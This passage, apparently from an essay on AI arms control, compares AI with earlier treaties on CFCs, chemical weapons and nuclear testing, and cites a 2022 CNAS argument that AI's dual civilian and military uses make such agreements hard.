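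AI's military value may be the hardest difference from earlier treaties to overcome. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued in 2022 that arms control for AI would be difficult because the technology is widespread, many of its applications are both civilian and military, and its full potential is still unknown. Armies had little use for CFCs, and the great powers could give up chemical weapons because they had more useful weapons. Nuclear weapons mattered far more to them, and the 1963 treaty let them keep building and testing those. An AI agreement that exempted military systems might be easier to sign for the same reason, but it would let both armies build systems that the agreement barred companies from building.
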